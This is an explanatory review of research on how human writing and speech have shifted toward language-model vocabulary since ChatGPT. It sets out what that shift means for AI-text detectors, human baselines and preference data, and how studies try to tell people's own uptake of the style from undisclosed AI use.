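# When humans write like AI: what happens to human baselines and AI-text detectors

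## How detectors, benchmarks and training depend on human writing

Artificial intelligence research often uses human writing as a standard. Programs that detect AI-written text learn from samples of what people write. Researchers who want to know whether a model has reached human level test people on the same tasks, and developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. Each of these uses needs a *human reference sample*, meaning texts or answers that stand for "human". Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost any published text could go into such a sample, because a person had almost certainly written it. For many recent texts, it is no longer clear whether a person wrote them, a condition that Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call human-authorship indeterminacy in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. Some evidence also suggests that people's own habits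 are shifting toward those of the models.

In 2026, a nurse might answer a public forum question about how to prepare for a first week of night shifts, writing one paragraph without using AI. Her sentences are evenly balanced, one begins with "Furthermore", and she calls a dark bedroom "crucial", so the answer reads like a chatbot's. The forum's detector labels it as AI, and the moderators delete it. A research team that compares models' answers with people's has already saved a copy as "human". Forum members had also voted it above a terser reply, and a company that trains models on such votes records a preference for this kind of answer. Another company uses the paragraph as a training example because it wants a model that answers the way ordinary people do. Only the detector is wrong about who wrote the paragraph. The problem for the research team and the two companies is that her style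 may reflect several years of people reading chatbots, rather than how people would have written anyway.

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes working for days on a proposal and getting a reply that asked for "a more human touch". He says his writing resembles ChatGPT's because of the way he learned English. In *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, Karnaukh studied online accounts by academic authors with the same complaint, and argues that faulty software cannot fully explain the problem. Conventional academic prose resembles model output, so authors who follow the conventions carefully are more likely to have their work mistaken for AI text.

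### Why model text has a recognisable style

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it and repeats. It learns those probabilities from an enormous collection of text. After this training alone, it continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model at this stage receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated dates and scraps of web pages.

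Further training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person picks, producing *preference data*. They use this data to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would choose. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style.

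Researchers disagree about how much of the recognisable style comes from that stage. Juzek and Ward (2025) argue in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that the people who rate answers very slightly prefer certain words, and that training at scale amplifies this preference into overuse of words such as "delve". Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that the style arises because users mostly ask for explanations, so the model draws on the formal, expository part of its varied training text. On this account, once the model has produced a heading or a list, it is more likely to produce others. Mahapatra's case against human feedback rests on comparing four models before and after further training, which is weak evidence for ruling it out.

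The two accounts can both be true. Freeburg (2026) combines them in *The Last Fingerprint* to explain how models use em dashes. On this account, models pick up the tendency from training text full of markdown, a simple formatting code in which dashes mark boundaries, and each developer's feedback then strengthens or suppresses it. That would explain why models from different companies have different habits. Whatever the origin of these habits, the same few models answer enormous numbers of people with the same leanings. An *AI-associated feature* is a word, construction or habit, such as the nurse's "crucial", that language models use markedly more often than people did before late 2022.

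### What each system takes as human

A *detector* is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes how developers usually build one. They collect human text from before 2022, ask a language model to rewrite each piece, and train a classifier to tell the originals from the rewrites. The originals are a *frozen reference*, a sample of human writing fixed at one date. The sample is free of chatbot influence, but it gets older every year, and the detector compares the nurse's paragraph with how people wrote in 2021 or earlier.

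A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on a task, against which researchers compare a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing general AI, says that for a fair baseline, people must do the same tasks as the model under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their answers are collected fresh, so they are as recent as the test. If the participants have come to write like models, or let a model write for them without saying so, the model will look closer to human even though it hasn't changed.

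Preference data depends on human choices. Raters usually choose between two model outputs, so the dataset may contain no human prose. Long exposure to chatbot prose could make a rater fond of it or sick of it. Some datasets do use human text. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses collections of forum answers that people both wrote and voted on, which is how a paragraph like the nurse's can end up in preference data.

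Yuan and colleagues also explain that people may want an assistant to be patient and thorough but give brief or incomplete answers to the same question themselves. A chatbot usually needs to match what people prefer, while a model that stands in for survey respondents or experiment participants needs to match how they behave. Developers of such a model may adopt a *resemblance target*, an alignment goal defined as closeness to what humans say, choose or do. The model is then meant to reproduce the human reference sample, including any AI-associated features in it.

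### Four reasons why recent writing can look like AI

When a supposedly human text from 2026 is full of AI-associated features, the simplest explanation is that a model wrote it. *Undisclosed AI use* means presenting as one's own a text that a model wrote or reworded. Wholly generated text does not belong in a human sample, and excluding it requires evidence of how the text was written, such as supervised writing sessions or saved drafts.

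Often, though, a person writes a draft and a model edits it, so neither "human" nor "machine" is an accurate label. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that most definitions of LLM-generated text are broad enough to include paraphrase and translation. One definition they cite covers anything a machine has modified. Applied strictly, it would class a researcher's account of their own findings as machine text because a model had corrected the English. It makes more sense to record what kind of help the writer had, and to decide in advance which kinds still count as human. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes tools that already use four categories, including humanised machine text and human text polished by a model.

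A saved draft is even more useful, because it allows a comparison with what the person would have done alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays from 2021, along with expert feedback and the revisions people had made. Models then edited the same drafts, so each machine edit could be compared with a human one.

A third possibility is that the writer has picked up the style. *Uptake* is a person's own use of AI-associated features in language produced without a model. It may not require using a chatbot. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California describes people who do not use AI but write more like it because they want to sound polished and influential. Their text is human, and a sample that leaves it out misrepresents how people write now. Correcting this means renewing the sample and retesting whatever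 relies on it. Identifying uptake is harder, because a detector analyzes only the finished text. *Technohybridism* (2026) suggests either estimating how people would have written without AI or running an experiment that exposes some people to AI text and compares them with people who were not exposed.

AI can also lead people to avoid its style. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes writers who make their prose less polished because polish now looks suspicious. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Axios that he tries to avoid em dashes.

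Finally, language also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as shifts in research topics and writing conventions. *Human drift* means any change over time in how people write, whether or not AI caused it. To separate out the changes AI didn't cause, researchers need to estimate how writing would have changed without it. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, fit a straight line to each word's frequency in the years before ChatGPT, extend it forward, and count only departures from the line as possible effects of AI. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, adds control lists of ordinary words that used to be about as common as the AI-associated ones, because drift unrelated to AI should make both more common. Neither method helps somebody like Olang', whose English already resembled AI writing. He needs a reference sample that includes writers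 like him.

Confusing undisclosed AI use with uptake does the most damage, because the two require conflicting remedies. If a university mistakes uptake for undisclosed use, it accuses honest students. If a detector's developer mistakes undisclosed use for uptake, machine text enters the renewed sample of human writing, and the next detector is trained to classify it as human. According to Ren and colleagues, text from before 2022 is increasingly outdated, newer text is not guaranteed to be written by humans, and it is expensive to pay writers and make sure that none of them uses a model.

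### Distance between human and model text

Suppose a crude detector labels a paragraph as AI whenever it contains "crucial", and the word appears in 5 of 100 human paragraphs from 2021 and 25 of 100 paragraphs from a model. The detector's *false-positive rate*, the share of human texts that it labels as AI, is 5 percent. Its *detection rate*, the share of AI texts that it labels as AI, is 25 percent. Calculating a false-positive rate requires texts known to be human.

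A distribution lists how often each possibility occurs. Here, a paragraph either contains the word or doesn't, and the shares are 0.05 and 0.95 for people and 0.25 and 0.75 for the model. The *total variation distance*, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is half the sum of the differences between their shares, ignoring their signs. Here it is (0.20 + 0.20)/2, or 0.20. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

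Ren and colleagues use this distance to state a limit on every possible detector:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + distance)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human texts that a detector labels correctly and the share of AI texts that it labels correctly. The crude detector labels 95 percent of the human paragraphs and 25 percent of the model's correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 60 percent, the highest possible for a distance of 0.20. Real detectors can do much better because they use far more of the text than one word, and whole texts by people and models can differ much more than their use of a single word does. Other measures of distance suit other purposes. Yuan and colleagues use a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows when a model gives too little probability to answers that people give.

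Now suppose the habits change while the detector stays the same.

| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Distance | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 60% |
| People use the word more | 15% | 25% | 0.10 | 55% |
| The model uses the word less | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 55% |

The distance between human and model writing halves whichever of the two shifts toward the other, but each shift harms different people. The detector flags three times as many honest writers when human writing shifts, and lets more machine text through when the model's writing does. A developer who tests only on the 2021 paragraphs will miss the human shift and keep reporting a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

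Models' writing changes, sometimes because developers want it to. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) turn traits of human conversation into a score and train models to raise it. Freeburg notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users. According to Geng, Dong and Poibeau, newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so a list of AI-associated words goes out of date too.

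Newer models do not always sound more human. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes the marketing agency Graphite's comparison of word use in articles by models and by people on matched topics. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude moved closer to human word use in its latest version, while OpenAI's GPT moved further away. For news writing, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models are no closer to people in the variety of their grammar and vocabulary. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to narrow overall but never close.

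The same arithmetic can run backwards, from a word's frequency to the share of a collection that AI wrote. In the example the model uses "crucial" at five times the human rate, a figure that Mahapatra calls the amplification ratio. Say that the word appears in 7 of every 100 paragraphs in a forum's 2026 archive. Geng and colleagues treat a collection as a mixture of human and model text. If a share *s* of the archive came from the model, and everybody else wrote as people did in 2021, then

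0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.25 × *s* = 0.07

and *s* is 0.10, so a model wrote a tenth of the archive. But the count would be the same if no model had written a word of it and the forum's members had simply grown fonder of "crucial". Liu, who counts such words in answers on the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, has no record of who used a model. Counting many words instead of one makes the estimate steadier, but it still assumes that the people in the archive write as they did in 2021.

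## Measuring whether written language has moved toward AI output

Researchers usually measure how far written language has moved toward AI output by counting words that language models favour. They compare how often these words occur in a large collection of texts before and after November 2022. Most of the effort goes into estimating how common the words would have become without AI. Some researchers instead measure how much writers differ from one another. Either measure can change without the other, so someone who relies on a human reference sample may need both.

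### Choosing the words and their controls

The most direct way to find AI-associated words is to have a model rewrite texts from before ChatGPT and see which words become more common. Geng and colleagues did this with 2,000 research abstracts from the first ten months of 2022. The rewrites cover the same content as the originals, so a difference in vocabulary comes from the model and its instructions. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) wanted realistic instructions, so they asked colleagues and students which prompts they use to improve their own prose. They then applied ten of these prompts to 3,000 passages from papers on language processing.

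Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, uses continuations instead of rewrites. A model finishes a news sentence from its first half, and Juzek compares the model's second half with the journalist's. Across 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. The words identified this way depend partly on the model used. Juzek's ranking of English words from an OpenAI model correlated at 0.85 with the ranking from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 with the ranking from Google's Gemini.

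A third approach avoids guessing which models and prompts researchers use because it needs no model. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that became unusually common in 2024. But because they selected words whose use had risen, that rise is weak evidence of a general change. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, avoids this problem by choosing words in one half of the journals and measuring their frequency in the other.

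Studies also track control words to see what happened to vocabulary that models don't favour. Juzek chose 20 words per language that the model and the journalists used about equally often, and in a second check also matched them by part of speech. In medical papers, Matsui (2025) compared 84 common academic phrases with 135 terms that earlier studies had linked to AI, 103 of which had become markedly more common by 2024.

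Synonyms make poor controls for measuring AI's effect on a word's frequency, because AI may change their frequency too. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) asked whether "crucial" was replacing words such as "essential" and "key", or whether the change went beyond swapping synonyms. If AI leads writers to replace "essential" with "crucial", using "essential" as a control exaggerates the effect. If AI makes both words more common, the control hides part of the effect.

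### From a raw rise to an excess

Suppose a word occurs 10 times per million words before ChatGPT and 25 times per million afterwards. It has become 2.5 times as common. Over the same period, the control words rose by 10 percent, so the researcher divides by 1.1:

excess factor = (25/10) / 1.1 ≈ 2.3

Without AI, the word would presumably have reached 11 per million, so the excess is also 14 occurrences per million. Kobak and colleagues report both a ratio and a gap because neither is enough alone. In 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected but was still rare. "Potential" had a modest ratio, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which is a much larger change in what readers see. Kobak and colleagues count the abstracts that contain a word, so an author who repeats it ten times in one abstract is counted only once.

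The control words remove changes that affect vocabulary in general, but not a trend specific to one word, which may have been rising for a decade. To account for that trend, researchers extend it forward. Kobak and colleagues drew a straight line through 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. If a word appeared in 4 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 5 percent in 2022, its projected frequency for 2024 would be 7 percent. Two years provide little data for such a projection. If the 2022 figure is half a point too high, the 2024 projection is a point and a half too high.

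A longer baseline gives a steadier trend line. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) fitted their lines to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022. Geng and colleagues fitted theirs to 2015–2021 and checked that the lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-fitted line becomes less trustworthy the further it extends. By late 2026, these lines extend almost four years past the last usable data.

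Lee estimated how large a false excess the method can produce by running the same calculation on years before ChatGPT, when the true effect of chatbots was zero, and varying how far ahead he extrapolated. Single words showed false excesses of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. An excess of one point in a later year is therefore weak evidence of a real change, while an excess of 16 points is far outside the usual error. The test is easy to run, so anyone judging a claim about changing vocabulary can ask for it.

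### Ruling out changes in topic

Words also become common because people write about new things. During the Covid pandemic, "lockdown" and "coronavirus" rose even more abruptly than "delves" did later. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted 900 unusually frequent words by hand into topic words and style words. Those from the pandemic were almost all topic words. In 2024, 379 of the 454 unusually frequent words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic would not make researchers in every field write "showcasing" and "underscores", so this is good evidence that new topics were not the main cause of the 2024 rise.

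A collection can also change because different people contribute to it. In the Korean data, the mix of journals and the use of section headings in abstracts changed, which at first produced a false thirtyfold excess in a year before ChatGPT. Lee removed it by following a fixed panel of journals and standardising the headings. Miletić and Falk kept only papers from conferences and workshops that took place in both of their study periods. They still found that "prompt" replaced "embedding" as the field's methods changed, along with stylistic replacements such as "utilize" for "use".

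Lee also ran two tests of how much of the Korean change could be due to changes in topic, and a substantial shift in style remained in both. In 2026, the share of abstracts containing at least one word from his list was 33.0 percentage points above the expected level. When he kept only the words that three language models had independently classified as style, the excess fell to 14.7 points. When he instead compared each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, the excess was 34.1 points. A shorter list matches fewer abstracts whatever the cause, so topic may not explain the whole drop in the first test.

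### How far vocabulary has moved

The evidence is strongest for research abstracts. Kobak and colleagues found that no word in biomedical abstracts exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point from 2013 to 2019. In 2024, the share of abstracts with at least one of ten common style words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", was 13.4 points higher than expected. The change has continued. Holzwarth and colleagues report that "these" appeared in half of the biomedical abstracts of December 2025, compared with an expected third. The rise of such an inconspicuous word suggests that the shift extends well beyond a few flowery verbs.

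Lee examined 398,296 Korean abstracts and found that their vocabulary changed a year later than that of the English abstracts of the same articles. The Korean abstracts showed no excess word use in 2023, a first rise in late 2024, and a steep rise through 2025 that flattened in mid-2026. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest, imply") appears in 21.4 percent of the 2026 abstracts, against an expected 5.3 percent. Plainer expressions became less common, and *araboda* ("look into") fell to a quarter of its expected frequency. The date after which collected text is no longer a safe sample of human writing therefore varies by language and genre.

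The vocabulary of news has shifted less toward AI output. Juzek compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024 in 34 languages, tracking the 20 content words in each language that the model overused most. On average, these words became 15.1 percent more common, while control words became 4.5 percent less common. Dividing 1.151 by 0.955 gives an excess factor of roughly 1.2. The AI-associated words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight. They rose by 25.5 percent in English, 70.8 percent in German and 88.9 percent in Romanian. Juzek could trace ten of the languages back to 2012. In those, selected AI-associated words were fairly stable or rising slowly until 2022, then rose considerably.

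Juzek's average depends on the length of the word list. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the rise is 9.9 percent. The news collection contains shuffled sentences with no source information, so Juzek could not check whether the mix of outlets had changed. Such a change may account for some of the falls, which reached 33.2 percent in Persian and 22.2 percent in Korean. The Korean news data also end in 2024, when Lee's abstracts had only begun to change, so they may end too early to show a shift.

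In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared about 33,000 English news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. They counted the style words that Kobak and colleagues had found in biomedical abstracts. These words rose from 0.230 percent of the text in 2018 to 0.347 percent in 2024, an increase of about half. To check for chance variation, they split each year's articles into halves, which differed by only 0.016 percentage points. Sampling error therefore does not explain the rise, but data from two years cannot show whether the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek's longer series is better evidence on that point, though it covers fewer words.

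### Why a fixed word list stops working

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta report that "delve", the best-known sign of AI writing, began to appear less often in research abstracts soon after researchers publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. The frequency of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors now choose among a model's outputs or edit them to avoid conspicuous words.

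The latest figures come from Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist who examined 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. According to TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'*, "delve" appeared in 2.75 percent of his abstracts from 2024 and 0.12 percent of those from 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year and may change. Mıhcı has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of HumanizeMy.ai, but Geng and Trotta independently found a change in the same direction.

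Mıhcı's wider list of AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics after late 2022. In mathematics, which he used as a control, it rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, which is too small a rise to distinguish from no change. Dividing the proportional rise in computational linguistics by that in mathematics, as with control words, gives an excess factor of about 5. This would be an underestimate if mathematicians had also begun to use AI, because the control would then include some of the effect it is meant to remove.

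The word "delve" peaked in 2024 and then nearly vanished, but this doesn't show that AI's influence did the same. The word could have disappeared because newer models stopped using it, because authors deleted it from model drafts, or because people avoided it in their own prose. Other words have since taken its place. Geng and colleagues found that "via" and "beyond" rose clearly above their expected frequency in paper titles only from 2025, and that newer models favour both. "Together" first declined in abstracts and then climbed rapidly, which matches a shift from older models that disfavour the word to newer ones that favour it. Lee found a similar turnover in Korean. A Korean model released in late 2024 uses the set of words that peaked that year, while a different set is common in abstracts from 2026.

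Long word lists stay useful for longer than single words. Holzwarth and colleagues reused the 379 style words from 2024 and found that almost all were still more common in 2025 than before ChatGPT. Lists still need updating, but if each year's list contains that year's favourites, part of any increase may come from a better choice of words. Researchers can avoid this by counting the words on every list over the whole period and reporting the old and new lists separately. It also helps to include words that models avoid, since few writers are likely to put them back in order to seem human. In the abstracts that Geng and colleagues studied, "the" and "of" have become less common, as they do when most models rewrite a text.

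### How much writers still differ

A word count describes average style. It doesn't show whether writers have become more alike, which requires a measure of *spread*. Researchers give each text a score for some feature of its style and calculate the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose five writers use an AI-associated word at these rates per 10,000 words:

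| | Five writers' rates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Everybody adds 4 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Everybody moves halfway to the mean | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Two writers add 10 | 2, 4, 6, 18, 20 | 10 | 56 |

If everybody uses a word more, its average frequency rises but the differences between writers remain, whereas a move toward the middle shrinks those differences without showing up in a word count. When only some people adopt an AI-like style, the group's writing becomes more varied, so a community that adopts it gradually could first diverge and later converge.

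An old human reference sample no longer represents typical writing if the mean has changed. If the variance has fallen, a new sample contains fewer unusual writers, and a detector trained on it would have less chance to learn that unusual writing can also be human.

The largest study of spread is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The paper reports three studies on seven datasets with over 880,000 texts. The first scores the complexity of writing in Reddit stories, local news articles from the Patch network and computer science abstracts, and tracks the scores' monthly variance from 2018. A regression then separates the long-term trend from a sudden jump at ChatGPT's release and from a change in trend afterwards.

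The variance declined after the release in all three collections. It was already falling in the abstracts and then fell faster. The Reddit stories showed no clear trend before the release, and their decline began afterwards. Most of the effect in the Patch articles was a sudden drop at the release, which is surprisingly quick for a new tool to change a newsroom's prose. The Patch data end a year later, and the decline during that year is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

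Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate the share of AI texts in each month, and tested whether that share helped to predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because it depends on twenty months of history from each series, out of only 83 months in total. Even a solid result would show only that changes in the AI share tended to come before changes in variance.

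Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment is stronger evidence about cause. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. When asked to rephrase the texts, GPT-3.5 reduced the variance among the abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0070, and Llama 3 halved it among the stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. They report statistically significant reductions of 21 to 50 percent. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, their variance rose to 0.0111. In 87 percent of cases, the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original, so the models mostly changed how the texts sounded.

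Rewriting also removed some information about the writers. In the second study, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's writing, then applied them to model rewrites of the same texts. Accuracy, measured by a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false ones, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. The errors were also skewed, for instance toward classing writers as older than they were, so rewriting had shifted the average as well as narrowing the spread. The third study traced this to particular habits and found that some links between word choice and personality survived rewriting while others vanished.

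Fitterer and colleagues also looked for homogenisation, but they measured the variety of words within each news article. One measure, the share of distinct words in a sliding 50-word window, changed by 0.00110 between 2018 and 2024, about as much as it differed between the two halves of a single year. A second measure, which corrects for text length, also barely changed. The third, the average number of words before repetition passes a fixed limit, rose from 214 to 255, so by that measure the articles became more varied. These results do not contradict those of Sourati and colleagues, because varied articles could still resemble one another if every journalist adopted the same rich vocabulary. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that such measures can detect homogenisation across a large collection of texts.

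Groups of writers can also converge with each other. Holzwarth and colleagues measured the share of biomedical papers that used at least one of a fixed set of 251 style words. In 2022 the share was 92 percent for mainly English-speaking countries and 79 percent for the rest of the world. By 2025 the shares were 96 and 95 percent. Some convergence was bound to happen, because a share that starts at 92 percent has little room to rise. But the other countries caught up almost entirely within three years, and their authors' vocabulary lost much of what had distinguished it.

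### What the counts mix together

None of these collections records how each text was written. A rise in AI-associated words or a fall in variance can come from undisclosed AI use, from uptake, or from both. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two causes. They treat the excess as a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a model processed, which is correct only if uptake is negligible. They accept this condition because they hypothesize that people adopt AI vocabulary much more slowly than they paste it in.

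Holzwarth and colleagues make the same assumption and note that their results broadly agree with surveys in which researchers report using AI to write. This agreement makes it likely that direct AI use accounts for much of the change in abstracts. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because someone who edits every paper with a chatbot may also have picked up its writing habits. News could be different, since the style words rose there too even though Fitterer and colleagues expected professional newsrooms to publish little AI text.

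Which words appear together in a text offers a clue to whether a model rewrote it. In Lee's 2026 abstracts, 7.3 percent of those with a newly popular word also contained *salpyeoboda*, a declining verb for "examine", compared with 12.7 percent of those without one. The new words tend to appear together and replace older ones in the same abstract. A model's rewrite would produce this pattern, which fits poorly with authors picking up one fashionable word at a time. But Lee notes that an author who had adopted the whole style would also produce it.

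Unscripted speech avoids part of the problem, since a speaker cannot easily paste in a draft. For writing, Fitterer and colleagues propose comparing texts from before ChatGPT with new texts that people write without AI under controlled conditions. Any difference would have to come from the writers themselves, although it would still include changes in human writing that AI did not cause.

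## Telling people's own adoption of AI style from undisclosed AI use

Uptake and undisclosed AI use can change a collection of texts in exactly the same way. If a model wrote a share *s* of the texts, and everybody else has moved a fraction *u* of the way from their old habits to the model's, the collection as a whole has moved by

*s* + *u* − *su*

In the earlier forum archive example, the use of "crucial" had risen a tenth of the way from the human rate to the model's, so this total is 0.10. It could come from an *s* of 0.10 with no uptake, a *u* of 0.10 with no AI text, or a value of about 0.05 for both. Counting more words doesn't help if people take up all of them to the same degree, because every word then gives the same total.

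To tell people's own adoption of AI style from undisclosed AI use, researchers need a setting where they already know the extent of one of them. They can study speech that no model could have written, try to remove AI text from a collection, or run an experiment that controls who is exposed to AI text.

### Unscripted speech

In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference presentations, and found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both abstracts and talks. Academic talks are often scripted, and a model may have written the script, so the rise in talks could still come from undisclosed AI use.

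Anderson and colleagues therefore studied conversational podcasts. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the 22.1 million words of conversation. These 20 became about 23 percent more common on average. Use of their synonyms rose by 3 percent, too little to distinguish from no change.

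Some of the words became more common and others less common. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" fell by 18 percent and "crucial" by 25 percent, even though "crucial" is one of the common style words that rose in biomedical abstracts. "Align" rose by 37 percent, perhaps because podcast guests now discuss whether AI is aligned with human values. Some of the counts are very small. The published rates imply that "boast" occurred about 9 times before 2022 and about 23 times afterwards.

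Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in both periods, so that a change in the mix of shows would not affect the result. But the episodes differ in length. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21 percent of the words in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one, so some of the change may reflect one host and his guests. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no estimate of how often people would have said these words if chatbots had never appeared.

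Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, try to provide one. The current version of their paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes (737,083 hours) published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept an episode only if at least two people took turns speaking and a program rated the speech as spontaneous. The program was trained on recordings that people had rated using signs such as filler words, hesitations and corrections.

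For each word that GPT models favour, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined use had followed the same path in the six years before ChatGPT. A mixture might be 60 percent one word and 40 percent another. They chose only words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid, and left out close synonyms because AI might have affected those too. They then used the mixture's frequency after November 2022 to estimate how often the favoured word would have been used without ChatGPT. Unlike a straight line extended from earlier years, the mixture also reflects later changes in podcasting that affect ordinary vocabulary.

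Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than the synthetic control predicted. To find out how often such a gap arises by chance, Yakura and colleagues ran the same procedure on 100 ordinary words. None departed as sharply from its own control, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The excess for "delve" was 32 percent in education podcasts, 31 percent in business podcasts and 9 percent in a general sample. In sports podcasts, the word was 7 percent rarer than predicted. This order roughly fits the idea that speakers who encounter more AI text adopt more of its words, but the data don't include what any speaker had read or used.

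The effect extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favour most, 28 rose in speech relative to their controls and 8 fell. The change was clearly different from zero for 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls. Words that GPT models avoid did not become rarer in speech. That may help distinguish people's own adoption of AI style from undisclosed AI use in writing, because a model that rewrites a text both adds words it favours and removes others. In Lee's Korean abstracts, plainer expressions became much less common. If favoured words rose in a collection of texts while avoided words held steady, that would suggest people were adopting the style themselves, although the evidence so far is a comparison between English speech and Korean prose.

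Some scripted episodes probably got through the filter, since the program that rates spontaneity is right about 90 percent of the time. If one in ten of the remaining episodes was scripted, and the others contained "delve" as often as predicted, the scripted ones would need to contain it 5.4 times as often as predicted to produce the overall excess of 44 percent. Model-written scripts could plausibly reach that level, since the word's use rose far more than that in biomedical abstracts. However, the rise hardly changed when Yakura and colleagues removed the channels that used the word most, so a handful of scripted shows probably doesn't explain it.

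### Recent writing that detectors judge to be human

For written text, researchers can try to remove whatever a model wrote and compare the rest with older prose. Ren and colleagues did this with abstracts of AI papers from 2020 and 2025. They ran five detectors on every sentence from 2025 and kept only those with an average probability above 0.9 of being human. A language model then proposed 256 features of style and 256 of subject matter, and labelled each sentence with them. Ren and colleagues then tested how well each set could distinguish the remaining 2025 sentences from the 2020 ones.

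Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence from 2025 gets a higher score for being recent than one from 2020, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subject-matter features scored 0.752, while style features scored only 0.549. Mentions of chain-of-thought reasoning and tool-using agents were signs of 2025, and mentions of reinforcement learning and autonomous driving were signs of 2020. Many style features that seemed informative in one half of the data were associated with the opposite year in the other half.

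The result shows that subject matter changed more than style among the sentences that passed the filter. It is partly circular as evidence about how people write. The detectors were trained to recognize model output, so the filter was more likely to remove writing by people who had adopted that style. Suppose that 15 of 100 people who write without AI now use "crucial", up from 5 in 2020, and that a filter drops every text containing the word. Nobody in the remaining sample would use it, and human writing would appear to have moved away from AI style.

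A real detector weighs many features at once, so the distortion is less extreme than this. But the filter was strict. Ren and colleagues' sentence counts imply that it discarded about 62 percent of the 2025 sentences, and they cannot know how many of the discarded sentences were written by people without AI. They acknowledge that their comparison may understate any change in style. A looser filter would let in more AI text, which would then look like people adopting AI style. To avoid both errors, researchers would have to select texts by something other than the writing itself.

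### Conversations with chatbots

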